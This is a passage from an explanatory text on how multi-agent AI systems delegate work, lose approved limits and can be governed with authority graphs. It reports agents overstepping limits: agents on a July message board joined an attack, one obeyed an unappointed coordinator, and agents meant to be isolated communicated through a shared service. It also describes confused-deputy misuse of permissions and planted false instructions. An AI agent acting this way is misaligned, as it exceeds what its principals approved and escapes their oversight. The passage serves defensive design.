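Spending can add up in the same way. Mara approved $50 for the whole repair. If the planner, coder, tester and helper each check only their own spending against that limit, each can spend $40 without detecting that the total has reached $160.

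This is the hardest mechanism to find in a log, because every entry can be correct on its own. To find it, someone has to add up the spending across agents or follow the same data from one agent's log to the next. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, reports that faulty runs often finish without a hard error signal, so error messages are not much help either.

### How small errors build up

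A calculation shows how a low error rate can affect a large job. Suppose one agent makes three assignments, each recipient makes three more, and so on for four levels, for a total of 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 assignments. Suppose also that each hand-off independently has a 2% chance of taking the work out of scope, and that work never returns to scope once it has left. The 2% figure is illustrative.

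An assignment at depth *d* is in scope only if all *d* hand-offs leading to it stayed in scope, and the probability of that is 0.98^*d*. The expected number of out-of-scope assignments is the sum of 3^*d* × (1 − 0.98^*d*) over the four depths.

| Depth | Assignments | Chance that each is out of scope | Expected number out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.0% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.0% | 0.36 |
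| 3 | 27 | 5.9% | 1.59 |
| 4 | 81 | 7.8% | 6.29 |
| All | 120 | | about 8.3 |

About three quarters of the out-of-scope work is at the bottom of the chain, furthest from the person who approved the job. The chance that at least one assignment is out of scope is about 91%. The expected number of out-of-scope assignments depends heavily on the assumed chance that a hand-off goes out of scope, rising from about 2 at 0.5% per hand-off to about 37 at 10%.

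Early errors do the most damage. If one of the first three assignments goes outside the approved scope, the 39 below it do too, whereas an error at the bottom affects only one assignment. The first three are 2.5% of all assignments, but errors in them account for about 29% of the expected out-of-scope assignments (2.4 of 8.3).

If a check at the hand-off caught and corrected nine in ten of these errors, the error rate would fall to 0.2% and the expected number of out-of-scope assignments would fall to about 0.85. About one job in five would still contain an out-of-scope assignment.

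Experiments on false information also suggest that where an error starts affects how far it spreads. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the instructions of the first agent in six multi-agent frameworks. In five of the six, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some systems with a reviewer. In two frameworks where a central agent coordinates workers, an error planted in the central agent reached every agent, but one planted in a worker had an infection rate of only 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. Errors were also harder to correct late, because other agents had already built on them.

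These figures can't replace the assumed 2%, because a false fact isn't the same as a lost limit and agents have good reason to trust their own instructions. Errors also don't always spread. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six workflows and treated each agent as able to amplify, weaken or correct an error it received. Measurements of how individual agents responded predicted fairly well which conditions would let errors through to the final answer. The assumption that work never returns to scope is therefore pessimistic for a system whose agents often correct each other.

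### Copies of one model can fail together

The calculation treats each hand-off as independent of the others. But if all the agents are copies of one model, they have had the same training, so an ambiguous sentence that misleads one may mislead the rest. For example, if the planner writes "use realistic data", every copy might take this to include customer records.

When errors are perfectly correlated, either every hand-off in a job goes wrong or none does. With a 2% error rate, the expected number of out-of-scope assignments per job is 2.4, compared with 8.3 if errors are independent, because the errors are concentrated in fewer jobs. But all 120 assignments are out of scope in one job in 50. With independent errors, that happens only if all three of the first assignments go wrong, or in one job in 125,000. A designer who looked only at the average would think the correlated system was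 safer.

A check by another copy may not help in the bad case. If the checker also thinks "realistic data" includes customer records, it will approve all 120 assignments, even though it has caught nine in ten errors elsewhere.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on questions with two possible answers. The correlation between two copies' errors, ρ, was about 0.70. They estimated that *N* such copies are equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. Ten copies are therefore equivalent to about 1.4, and no number of copies can be equivalent to more than 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4. They traced much of the correlation to a stage of training that steers models towards preferred answers.

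Mixing models helps only partly. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.40 between different small models, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model marked another's answers, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

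Some of this similarity may come from the questions. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that two models will tend to fail together on hard questions even if neither depends on the other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Shared difficulty may explain part of this, since an unexpected event would increase the errors of all three. It matters less for Kim and colleagues' result, which concerns the choice among wrong answers. These studies give a designer reason not to assume that copies err independently, but they all used questions with known answers, so they don't measure how often copies misread the limits of an assignment in the same way.

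### A single agent drifts too

Someone could object that these problems have little to do with delegation. Hardy's confused deputy was a single program, and a single agent on a long job also summarises its earlier work, forgets limits and decides that extra tasks are justified.

The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose one agent does 120 steps in a row, has a 2% chance of leaving scope at each step, and never returns to it. On average, about 75 of its steps would be out of scope, compared with 8.3 in the branching job, where no chain is longer than four hand-offs. To do as well as the branching job, the single agent would need an error rate of about 0.12% per step, roughly a seventeenth of the 2% rate at hand-offs.

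Delegation is therefore worse in this respect only if a hand-off is much more likely to lose a limit than an ordinary step. There is some reason to expect this. A single agent may still be able to read Mara's original words, while an agent that receives an assignment may have only what the sender wrote.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compares one agent that played a game eight times and kept its whole history with eight agents that played once each and inherited only a note of up to 300 characters. Depending on the model, between 19% and 48% of the improvement that came from having the history was lost when agents relied on notes. The agents often hadn't worked out the game's rule well enough to write it down. The length limit doesn't fully explain the loss, since the designer could state the entire rule of one game in 261 characters. Using a stronger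 model did not remove the loss.

Better models do seem to help when the sender already knows what it needs to pass on. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models build AI agents for businesses. In the paper's own set-up, a coordinating agent wrote instructions for a coding agent that saw nothing else. The exact names of the input and output fields were lost in about 10% of builds, but the strongest models did not have this problem. A rule such as "do not use customer data" is more like a field name than a half-understood game, because Mara can state it exactly at the start. These results concern lost information rather than lost limits, so they don't establish the seventeenfold difference.

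Three of the six mechanisms require more than one agent: mistaking a peer's request for an order, counting peers' agreement as approval, and getting another agent to use permissions that the first one lacks. The other three can happen with a single agent, which can forget a limit, treat silence as consent, or take permitted steps that add up to a bad result. Delegation also lets many agents act on the same mistake at once, and it scatters the evidence across their logs.

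*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) cites a study by Cemri and colleagues of more than 1,600 recorded runs of multi-agent systems. They counted failures of all kinds, not only departures from scope, and concluded that better models would not be enough to remove them, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly designed organisation.

The way companies use agents today avoids much of the risk. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which draws on interviews with companies in mid-2026, describes customer-facing systems in which often only one agent is active at a time. When an agent passes a query to a specialist, it includes the whole original context, so the specialist can read the customer's own words and a poor summary does much less harm. An agent that receives one line from a peer on a busy message board lacks that context.

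## Choosing whether agents may assign work to their peers

Mara could prevent some of these failures by keeping her agents apart, but then the tester couldn't ask the coder what it had changed. At the other extreme, she could let any agent assign work to any other, as happened on the July message board. Three options fall in between, and the table shows how all five would apply to the invoice repair.

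| Option | Rule in the invoice repair | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | The coder and the tester work alone, and Mara or a fixed program combines their results | Separate attempts at one problem, or second opinions |
| One coordinator | Only the planner assigns work, and all results go back to it | Jobs that split cleanly into parts |
| Requests only | The planner assigns work, and the coder and the tester may ask each other for help | Jobs whose parts affect each other in ways the planner can't foresee |
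| Named partners | The coder may also assign test runs to the tester, on this repository and up to a set cost | Frequent, routine hand-offs between the same agents |
| Open assignment | Any agent may assign anything to any other | Cheap, reversible work for one principal, with a reliable automatic check |

With no contact, agents can't pass mistakes or instructions to one another, and Mara can read each log separately. They also can't correct one another, and two of them may do the same work. A no-contact rule needs a technical barrier to enforce it. OpenAI intended its July agents to work without contact, but they found a way to communicate through a shared software service.

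A single coordinator keeps the job easy to follow, but the coordinator has to understand each part well enough to describe it, and the other agents wait while it does.

If peers may make requests, the coder and the tester can help each other directly, while only the planner assigns work. This works only if agents decline requests they shouldn't carry out.

Under the named-partners option, Mara gives the coder the right to direct test runs, so the coder is strictly no longer the tester's peer for that work. The coder doesn't have to ask each time, and the tester knows which messages it must act on. But someone has to foresee which pairs will need this, write down the limits, and withdraw the right when the job ends.

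Open assignment requires no such foresight, and work can go to any agent with time to spare. However, the recipient can no longer tell from the sender's name whether a principal wants the work done, and Mara has to read all the messages to find out who is doing what.

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* recommends starting with the simplest arrangement that could work and changing it only where it works poorly. It suggests a coordinator for bounded subtasks, a team for long-running independent ones, and a shared store of information when agents build on each other's findings. These recommendations are a vendor's practical guidance, not experimental results.

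### The case for peer assignment

Sending work through a coordinator can make a job less safe as well as slower. Suppose the coder has changed how the export rounds currencies. The coder can identify the three invoices worth testing, while the planner has only the coder's report. If the coder has to go through the planner, the planner rewords the task and the tester works from the reworded version. If each hand-off has a 2% chance of losing a limit on the task, the chance of losing one is 2% when the coder assigns the test directly and about 4% when it goes through the planner.

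Sending the task through the planner can still be worthwhile, because the planner has Mara's original words and may detect that the coder's task goes beyond them. This makes the job safer if the planner catches more errors than its rewording adds, which it can't do if it only forwards messages.

A coordinator also limits how fast a team can work. If a planner takes 30 seconds to assign a task and a worker takes ten minutes to do it, the planner can keep about 20 workers busy. If each worker also asks the planner two questions per task, and each takes 30 seconds to answer, the number falls to six or seven. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a related problem in the company's research assistant. The lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish, so one slow search could hold up the whole system, and the lead could not redirect its subagents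 in the meantime. Coordinators don't have to work this way. Anthropic's newer example code, *Async Multi-Agent Orchestration with Claude*, includes subagents that run asynchronously.

Finally, if every assignment comes from the planner, a planner that misreads Mara's approval or is controlled by an attacker misdirects every agent. Tomašev and colleagues call a central delegator a single point of failure for this reason. They propose a market instead, in which an agent announces a task, others bid for it, and an agent that defaults may have to pay the extra cost of replacing it. They acknowledge that markets can go wrong too. For example, barely qualified agents might pass a task back and forth, so they suggest waiting periods and fees to discourage this.

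These are good arguments, but the first two mostly support letting peers talk. The coder can use a request to tell the tester which invoices matter, and two agents can answer each other's questions without either directing the other. Assignment also commits the tester to doing the work. If the tester may decline, the coder can't plan around the result, which matters when the coder needs 40 test runs in an afternoon but very little when it needs one.

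### The case against peer assignment

Mara knows where to look when the work goes wrong if a single coordinator assigned it. When agents can assign work to one another, the coder may have acted on a task from the tester, which got the idea from a helper, and each can blame the message it received. Tomašev and colleagues warn that long chains of delegation can leave an "accountability vacuum", because the person at the start cannot reasonably audit an agent many steps away.

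Good records would answer part of this objection. Mara is still responsible for a system in which she allowed open assignment, and if every task carried a good record of its origin, she could trace the work through any number of peers. A coordinator that summarises and discards what it receives may leave her with less information. But records help her only after the fact, and they don't make any agent responsible for noticing that the work as a whole has drifted.

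Another objection is that assignments may overlap or conflict. If the coder and the planner can both assign work, they may assign two agents to the same bug or ask the tester for incompatible things. Someone then has to decide which assignment takes priority.

Peer assignment also creates more ways for work to leave its approved scope. In a team of *n* agents, a coordinator can assign work along *n* − 1 routes, while open assignment creates *n*(*n* − 1). A planner, a coder, a tester and a helper would have 3 routes if one of them coordinated and 12 under open assignment. For the 1,200 agents on the July board, the number would rise from 1,199 to more than 1.4 million.

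These counts exaggerate the danger, since most routes in a large team will never carry a message, and many are harmless. If the helper assigns a spelling correction to the coder, little can go wrong. The route from the tester to Jon's operations agent is riskier than all the routes among Mara's own agents, because it leads to another principal's data. A better objection to open assignment is that nobody has decided which routes should exist.

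### What the performance comparisons found

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several kinds of team. (This is a different group from the Kim and colleagues who studied models' shared errors.) The researchers ran 260 combinations of model, team and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave the teams the same tools, prompts and overall budget as a single agent. In one kind of team, a coordinator divided the work and checked the results. In another, peers debated over several rounds until they reached a consensus.

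| Tasks | Success rate, one agent | With a coordinator | Peers in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 32% | 34.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |

Peers did better than the coordinated team on three of the five sets of tasks and worse on the other two, but the difference was never more than about five percentage points. The kind of task mattered far more. Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read company filings while another reads regulatory news. In Minecraft, however, a single agent could craft a wall in three steps. A coordinated team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

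On a sixth set of tasks, done on the command line, a coordinator reduced the success rate from 34.4% to 27.8%. That result and the software results come from only 20 tasks per combination, so each rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may coordinate better.

The study's best-supported finding is that extra agents tend not to help once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This isn't a strict rule, since peers did better than a single agent at office work, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. It's still a good reason for Mara to try one agent on a few old faults before she builds a team.

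The peers in this experiment exchanged answers and argued about them but did not assign work, so the results are evidence about whether peers should talk, and only indirectly about whether they should direct each other. Kim and colleagues also tested a hybrid team, with a coordinator and some communication between peers, which is the closest of their designs to the requests-only option. It averaged 44 turns, compared with 28 for the coordinated team, 26 for the debating peers and 7 for a single agent. Agents in the hybrid misunderstood each other or clashed over tasks in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% with a coordinator alone. The hybrid did not perform much better despite the extra turns. However, its peers communicated in set rounds, whereas Mara's agents would message each other only when they had something to ask.

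Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) described how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, tried to run a team of coding agents with equal status. Each agent checked a shared file, claimed a task and updated the file, with a lock to stop two agents from claiming the same task. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three. Cursor replaced the locks with a simpler method, but the agents then avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a whole feature.

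Cursor then separated the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, sometimes starting planners of their own. Each worker did one task without coordinating with the others. A judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of workers wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* later reported that the system had grown to thousands of agents, though Cursor did not intend the browser for outside use.

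By contrast, Carlini used no coordinating agent in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He ran 16 agents, and each claimed a task by writing a file named after it. If two picked the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another. Over two weeks, and for just under $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel.

The kind of work may explain the difference better than the hierarchy does. Carlini's agents could choose from hundreds of separate failing tests, and near-perfect tests showed when they had succeeded. The Linux kernel, however, was effectively one enormous test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this without adding a coordinator. He had an existing compiler build most of the kernel, so that each agent worked on faults in different files. His agents also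 had a separate lock for each task, while Cursor's agents queued for a single shared file.

Neither account is a controlled experiment. Cursor changed roles, prompts and models during its work, and its staff concluded that the prompts mattered more than the models or the surrounding software. Also, the equal-status agents in both systems chose their own tasks instead of assigning tasks to each other. Cursor's failure therefore shows that a team can suffer when no one is responsible for the hard problems, but not that peers assign work badly.

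Putting agents in a hierarchy doesn't stop them from blocking one another either. Cursor added an agent to check quality and resolve conflicts, then removed it because it held up the workers, who could resolve conflicts themselves. In a later version, planners that knew about one another blocked each other with competing edits, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

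The result most favourable to coordinators comes from Anthropic's research assistant, in which a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test. Anthropic also reports that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so the team probably used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. On a separate web-browsing test, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the team's gain is therefore likely to come from using more tokens. When Kim and colleagues held the number of tokens fixed, adding a coordinator made almost no difference to web research, although they used a different test.

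That research assistant is also evidence against the claim that duplicated work is a problem specific to peer teams, because its subagents duplicated work under a lead. When the lead gave a brief instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis and two others did the same research on 2025 supply chains. Early versions started as many as 50 subagents for a simple question. Kim and colleagues did find somewhat more overlap among debating peers than in coordinated teams, 0.50 against 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they describe the measure in one place as the share of subtasks that several agents did, and in another as the similarity of the agents' outputs. Peers who have just agreed on an answer will produce similar outputs whether or not they duplicated work.

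### What is known about safety

None of these comparisons recorded whether anyone had approved what the agents did. An agent that copied customer records without Jon's permission and then fixed the export would have counted as a success.

Kim and colleagues report that errors are amplified 17.2 times in teams without contact, 7.8 times among debating peers and 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures don't show that a coordinator makes a team nearly twice as safe as debating peers. They estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produced. Once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, the amplification factor had no significant effect of its own on performance. A simpler measure, the team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, gave factors of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

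Their count of forgotten context is more relevant, because forgetting a limit is one kind of forgotten context. Agents left out information they needed in 8.3% of cases under a coordinator, 11.2% among peers and 24.1% when they worked without contact with each other. These rates modestly support having someone check the work, but the tasks included no approvals for an agent to forget.

In the two coordinated systems that Xie and colleagues compared, the coordinator spread its own errors but largely contained those of its workers. Whether a coordinator is worth having therefore depends on where Mara expects errors to start. If the planner reads only her instructions and the workers read emails and web pages from strangers, errors are more likely to start with the workers, and the coordinator is probably worth having.

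Open assignment does not reliably prevent one agent from becoming the dominant coordinator. This happened on the July board although no one had appointed the agent. With an appointed planner, Mara at least knows which agent to watch and can stop it.

A ban on assignments would not be enough either, since most of the July agents seem to have joined the attack because of findings they read on the board. Mara also has to limit what her agents can reach.

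Carlini could probably give his agents so much freedom partly because their reach was limited. They worked in isolated containers without internet access, on one project for one principal, so an agent that chose a foolish task could do little more than waste money and break the compiler. Even so, he wrote that he worried about programmers deploying software they had never personally verified.

Measures that improve agents' performance can also let them act outside their assigned work. Cursor let agents change code outside their assigned areas and break things on purpose, because habits suited to working alongside people were holding the agents back. This is authorised on a research project whose owner has agreed to it. In the repository that produces Mara's invoices, the same freedom would let a coder assigned to the export rewrite the tax calculation.

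### What a delegator should settle first

Tomašev and colleagues argue that no structure is best for every task, and they list questions a delegator should answer before handing over work. They have not tested their proposed framework, and parts of it, such as contracts recorded on a blockchain, are meant for markets of agents that don't know each other. Several of the questions are useful on a much smaller scale.

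The delegator should first decide whether the task is worth delegating. Describing a task, agreeing on terms and checking the result all take effort, and for a short, predictable, low-stakes task they can take more effort than the task is worth. A delegator can do the work itself, give it to a subagent whose abilities it knows, use another agent it has reason to trust, or try one it has never worked with. Each choice requires a different amount of checking.

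An agent assigning work to a peer should decide how to check the result. Under "contract-first decomposition", a delegator hands over a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise keeps dividing it until each part meets that condition. For example, "Make these 12 invoices export with the correct totals" qualifies, but "Make the export reliable" is too vague. This rule is stricter than most offices would tolerate, and some work, such as deciding whether a design is good, will never satisfy it. But it suits peer assignment well, because a peer usually has less background than a coordinator for judging a vague result.

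Other traits of the task determine how closely to supervise it. A mistake in a draft email does no harm, but no one can recall the email once an agent sends it. A task that needs a lot of background exposes more private information to whoever does it. The delegator should also decide how much freedom to give the other agent, and the two should agree in advance how often that agent will report and what the delegator may inspect.

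The choice among the five options depends partly on *span of control*, a term from human organisations for the number of workers one manager can effectively manage. Here it covers both how many agents a coordinator can direct and how many a person can oversee without becoming tired or careless. Both numbers are lower for sensitive work, which needs closer attention. Adding approval requests doesn't necessarily increase oversight, because a person who gets too many starts to approve them by habit.

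Kim and colleagues roughly estimate the first limit. Extrapolating from small teams, they predict that a team of six would take about 69 turns and a team of ten about 157, compared with 7 for a single agent. They conclude that, on a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four agents leave each agent too little for its own reasoning. Cursor ran hundreds of agents, but it did not hold the budget fixed. It increased its span of control by letting planners start more planners and by having workers not talk to each other.

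An *authority gradient*, a term from aviation, is a gap in experience or standing so large that it interferes with communication. A senior person may assume that a junior one knows something and leave it out of the instructions, and the junior one may notice a problem and not mention it. If Mara's planner is a much stronger model than her tester, it may write "use realistic data", assuming that any competent agent would exclude customer records. The tester may then use those records without checking.

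Giving agents equal status doesn't guarantee that they will act as though they can object to an assignment. In July, an agent reasoned that it should obey a coordinator that had no authority over it. The coordinator also doesn't have to be the strongest model. Kim and colleagues found that, in web research, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one, for models from all three companies. The Decoder reports that Cursor later arrived at the opposite arrangement for coding, with the strongest models planning and cheaper ones writing most of the code. The right choice probably depends on whether the planning or the execution is harder.

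For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose a "liability firebreak", a point where an agent must either take full responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal to renew its authority. An AI agent can't be liable for anything, so the first option is available only if a company agrees to accept that responsibility. Within Mara's team, a firebreak means stopping to ask her.

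### A decision procedure for the invoice repair

Mara can start with the strictest option that might work and loosen it only where the job requires it.

1. *Would one agent do?* Anthropic, which sells models for this purpose, says in Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* that companies often use several agents where one would perform better. The invoice repair is small and its parts are closely linked, so Mara should try a single agent first. Suppose she does, and it keeps declaring the fault fixed when it isn't. She then has a reason to add a separate tester, and a planner to keep track of both.
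2. *Can the planner foresee what the agents will need from each other?* If so, one coordinator is enough. Here it can't, because the tester won't know what to ask about a change until it sees the change fail. Mara lets the coder and the tester make requests, and tells both that they may decline.
3. *Does one hand-off recur so often that requests are a nuisance?* The coder needs the export tests after every change. The tests are cheap, anyone can check the results, and a bad run does no damage. Mara makes the coder a named partner that may assign test runs to the tester, on this repository only, up to $10 of her $50. The tester gets no corresponding right, because it has no routine work for the coder.
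4. *Could a hand-off reach someone else's agents, data or money, or do something no one can undo?* If so, no agent may assign it to a peer, however convenient that would be. The people responsible for each side have to agree first.
5. *Is everything the agents can reach cheap, reversible, automatically checked and the responsibility of one principal?* Only then would Mara consider open assignment. A repository that produces real invoices does not qualify.

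The tester's need for customer records falls under the fourth question. Jon is responsible for the records, and once they leave the database, no one can be sure of recovering every copy. The tester therefore tells the planner what it needs, the planner asks Mara, and Mara asks Jon.

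## Drawing the authority graph

Mara has decided that her agents may get customer records only if she and Jon both agree. The agents and the software around them need that decision in a form they can check. An *authority graph* is a diagram or data structure that shows who may direct whom, and within what scope. The graph for the invoice repair fits on one page.

### Nodes, edges and scopes

The nodes of the graph are principals, agents and resources. Two kinds of arrow, or edge, connect them. A "may direct" edge runs from a principal or an agent to an agent that takes assignments from it. A "may use" edge runs from an agent to a resource and records what the computer system lets the agent do with that resource.

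Authority and permission need separate edges because either can exist without the other. If Mara used the same kind of arrow for both, an arrow from the tester to the operations agent and another from the operations agent to the database would look like an approved route from the tester to the database.

Every edge has a scope. *Authority Graph Formalisation* (Sempf, 2026), a specification for practitioners, divides the scope into four items: the kind of decision, what it applies to, the conditions and the limits. Sempf's test is whether software can tell if an action is within scope without a person interpreting the words. "Run the export tests in this repository, up to $10, until Friday" passes, but "do whatever the export needs" fails.

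Every chain of "may direct" edges has to start at a principal with the right to approve the work. Mara can be the root of a chain for work on her repository, but not for work on Jon's database. An agent can never be a root. An agent has no authority, whatever its permissions, if no path leads to it from a principal.

### Authority along a path

An agent's authority on a path is whatever every edge on that path allows. For a path π with edges e₁ to eₖ, where S(e) is the scope of an edge, the authority at the end is

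A(π) = S(e₁) ∩ S(e₂) ∩ … ∩ S(eₖ)

The symbol ∩ means intersection. For actions and resources, the intersection contains only the entries that appear on every edge. For budgets it is the smallest amount, and for deadlines the earliest date.

*Attenuation* is the rule that an agent may narrow authority when passing it on but never widen it. The formula guarantees this, because another edge can remove actions from an intersection but can't add any. If the planner wrote "copy database" on the tester's edge by mistake, the tester still couldn't do it, since Mara's edge to the planner doesn't include that action. Sempf treats an edge that widens scope as invalid. Rejecting the edge outright is useful because somebody notices the mistake.

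Several paths can lead to the same agent, and pooling their scopes is dangerous. Suppose Mara lets the operations agent read and write her repository for another job. The agent then has {read repository, write repository} from Mara and {read database, copy database} from Jon. If the software pools these scopes, the agent may copy customer records into Mara's repository, even though neither Mara nor Jon approved that transfer.

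This gets worse if the software stores scopes as two separate lists, one of the agent's actions (read, write, copy) and one of its resources (repository, database), and accepts any pairing. The principals approved four pairs, but the software would accept six. One of the extra pairs is writing to the database, which could destroy Jon's records.

It is safer to require a single path to cover everything an assignment needs. The operations agent may act on Mara's authority or on Jon's, but it may combine them only if both have approved the combination.

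### The tester's request on the graph

The table shows the part of the graph that matters for the customer records. It omits the coder, the budgets and the deadlines for brevity.

| From | To | Kind of edge | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | Planner | May direct | {read repository, write repository, run tests} |
| Planner | Tester | May direct | {read repository, run tests} |
| Tester | Repository | May use | {read repository, run tests} |
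| Jon | Operations agent | May direct | {read database, copy database} |
| Operations agent | Customer database | May use | {read database, copy database} |

The tester's authority is the intersection of the first two scopes, which is {read repository, run tests}. If the tester assigns "copy database" to the operations agent, the path from Mara gets a new edge with the scope {copy database}. This scope shares nothing with the tester's authority, so the intersection is empty and the operations agent refuses. Mara's agents can't fix this by adding edges, because any edge they add would start from the same limited scope.

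If the operations agent checks only its own permissions, it reaches the opposite answer and allows the copy, because the path from Jon includes "copy database". That would be correct for Jon's work, but this task is Mara's, so the agent has become a confused deputy. To avoid this, the check has to start from the principal whose task it is, so every assignment must include its path.

Mara could try adding "copy database" to the planner's and the tester's edges. The intersection would no longer be empty, but she has no right to approve the use of Jon's data, and the new scope would cover every customer.

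Instead, she and Jon create a root that represents both of them and is active only while both approve. They draw one edge from this root to the tester and another from the tester to the operations agent. The scope of each edge is to copy 20 masked records into the repository's test folder once, by Friday, for the export repair. Masking replaces details such as names and account numbers with invented ones. The intersection of the scopes along this path is that one copy, so a request for a 21st record or for real names still fails. Masking may remove whatever triggers the fault, such as an unusual character in a name, and the tester would then have to ask again.

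Sempf has a separate kind of edge for agreements like this, where two independently governed domains meet. It records whether both sides must agree, which side's rule applies in a conflict, and what each side keeps under its own control. His specification also includes edges that an analysis adds automatically wherever two scopes overlap. If Mara and Jon could both claim the right to decide about the same records, they would see the overlap from such an edge.

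### Checking the graph while the agents work

A diagram can stop the copy only if software checks it. *Overlaying Governance* builds its graph in OpenFGA, an open-source engine that stores relationships between users and resources and uses them to decide who gets access. The paper treats a delegation as a contract that is valid only while its conditions are met. For example, an employee may let an agent read her mailbox only from inside the company's network. The engine looks up the current delegations at every check, whereas the contents of an ordinary access token don't change after it is issued.

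An agent gets access to a resource only if a chain of delegations connects it to a human who may use that resource, and the agent has an active session in a part of the organisation that contains the resource. The researchers prove that their system never grants an agent access unless both conditions are met. The tester would be denied access, because no chain leads to it from Jon.

The proof doesn't establish whose task prompted the action. The paper describes a session as belonging to a particular delegation, but the formal check doesn't compare the two. An operations agent could therefore pass the check with a chain from Jon and a session opened for Mara's repair, which is the pooling problem again. A designer could fix this by recording the principal on each session and requiring the chain to start from that principal.

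Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The researchers tested invented document-sharing and messaging systems, the largest with about 786,000 stored relationships. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds, though some took much longer. Adding agents roughly doubled the average time in the larger systems.

### Finding who can reach a resource

To find out who can copy the database, Mara follows the edges backwards from it, keeping each path whose intersection still includes copying. She finds Jon's path, which covers everything, and the joint path, which covers 20 masked records.

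Once the masked records have been copied into the repository, this search misses the routes to them that don't lead back to the database. Every agent allowed to read the repository may now read the records, and the coder is allowed to send the test folder to an outside testing service.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore uses two graphs. The delegation graph records who passed authority to whom, and the provenance graph records where content came from and where it can go. Software checks both each time an agent calls a tool. When the coder tries to send the test folder, its delegation path may allow this, but the provenance graph shows that some of the files came from Jon's database. An email inbox would appear in both graphs, because an agent may be allowed to read it and strangers can send instructions to it. The paper is a review and offers the graphs as a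 common vocabulary, not a formal system. One of the main unsolved problems it lists is how to limit the combined effect of many permitted steps.

Agents can also work together to reach a resource that none of them could reach alone. In the trade-press opinion piece *Enterprise AI Agents Need Authority Maps Before They Get More Tools*, Tsipursky cites the July attack as a reason to test what a whole group can reach, not just review agents one at a time.

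In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) give a way to measure this. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a credentials file. For each one, they looked for groups of people and agents that could bring it about only if every member took part. The operations agent, the tester and the coder would be such a group for the outcome "customer records reach the outside testing service". Participants with the same rights belong to one "authority class", so a hundred identical helpers don't need separate analysis. An "operating configuration" is the set of settings and rules that stay fixed while individual agents start and stop.

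The researchers applied this to 13 configurations of three programming tools: OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. The table shows seven of them.

| Configuration | Possible outcomes, out of 599 | Average number of participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks for approval | 597 | 1.47 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, build mode | 537 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, plan mode | 537 | 1.00 |
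| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 1.86 |
| Gemini CLI, default with a model as reviewer | 552 | 2.84 |
| Gemini CLI, "Yolo" mode | 552 | 1.01 |

Full access in Codex adds only two outcomes. It mainly lets the agent produce 279 outcomes alone that previously needed a second participant's approval. In OpenCode's plan mode, the main agent can't edit files with the usual tool, but it can still edit them from the command line or delegate the edit to another agent, so every outcome possible in build mode is also possible in plan mode. Gemini CLI's plan mode removes the command line, and only 76 outcomes remain.

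A designer should therefore base "may use" edges on what an agent can bring about, not on the name of a setting. If Mara removes the coder's editing tool but leaves it a command line that can change files, the coder still has a "write repository" edge.

Chen and colleagues also distinguish two effects of adding an agent. They call the first replication: a helper that Codex starts can do alone everything its parent can, so more participants hold the same authority and nobody new has to agree. By contrast, a reviewer whose approval is necessary separates authority, because more participants must act together. Their averages count a model reviewer as a full participant, even if it shares the first agent's mistakes. The averages also measure only what is possible, not how often it happens.

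### Looking for cycles

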